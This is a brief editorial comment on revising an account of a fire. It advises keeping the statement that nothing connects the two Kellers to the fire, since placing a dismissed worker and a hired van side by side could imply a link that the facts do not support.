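A writer could make the account easier to read by moving the two Kellers into a separate paragraph on records that police have not linked to the fire. But the sentence stating that nothing connects the Kellers with the fire should stay wherever they appear, because mentioning a dismissed worker and a hired van close together is enough to suggest a story, even when every sentence is accurate.
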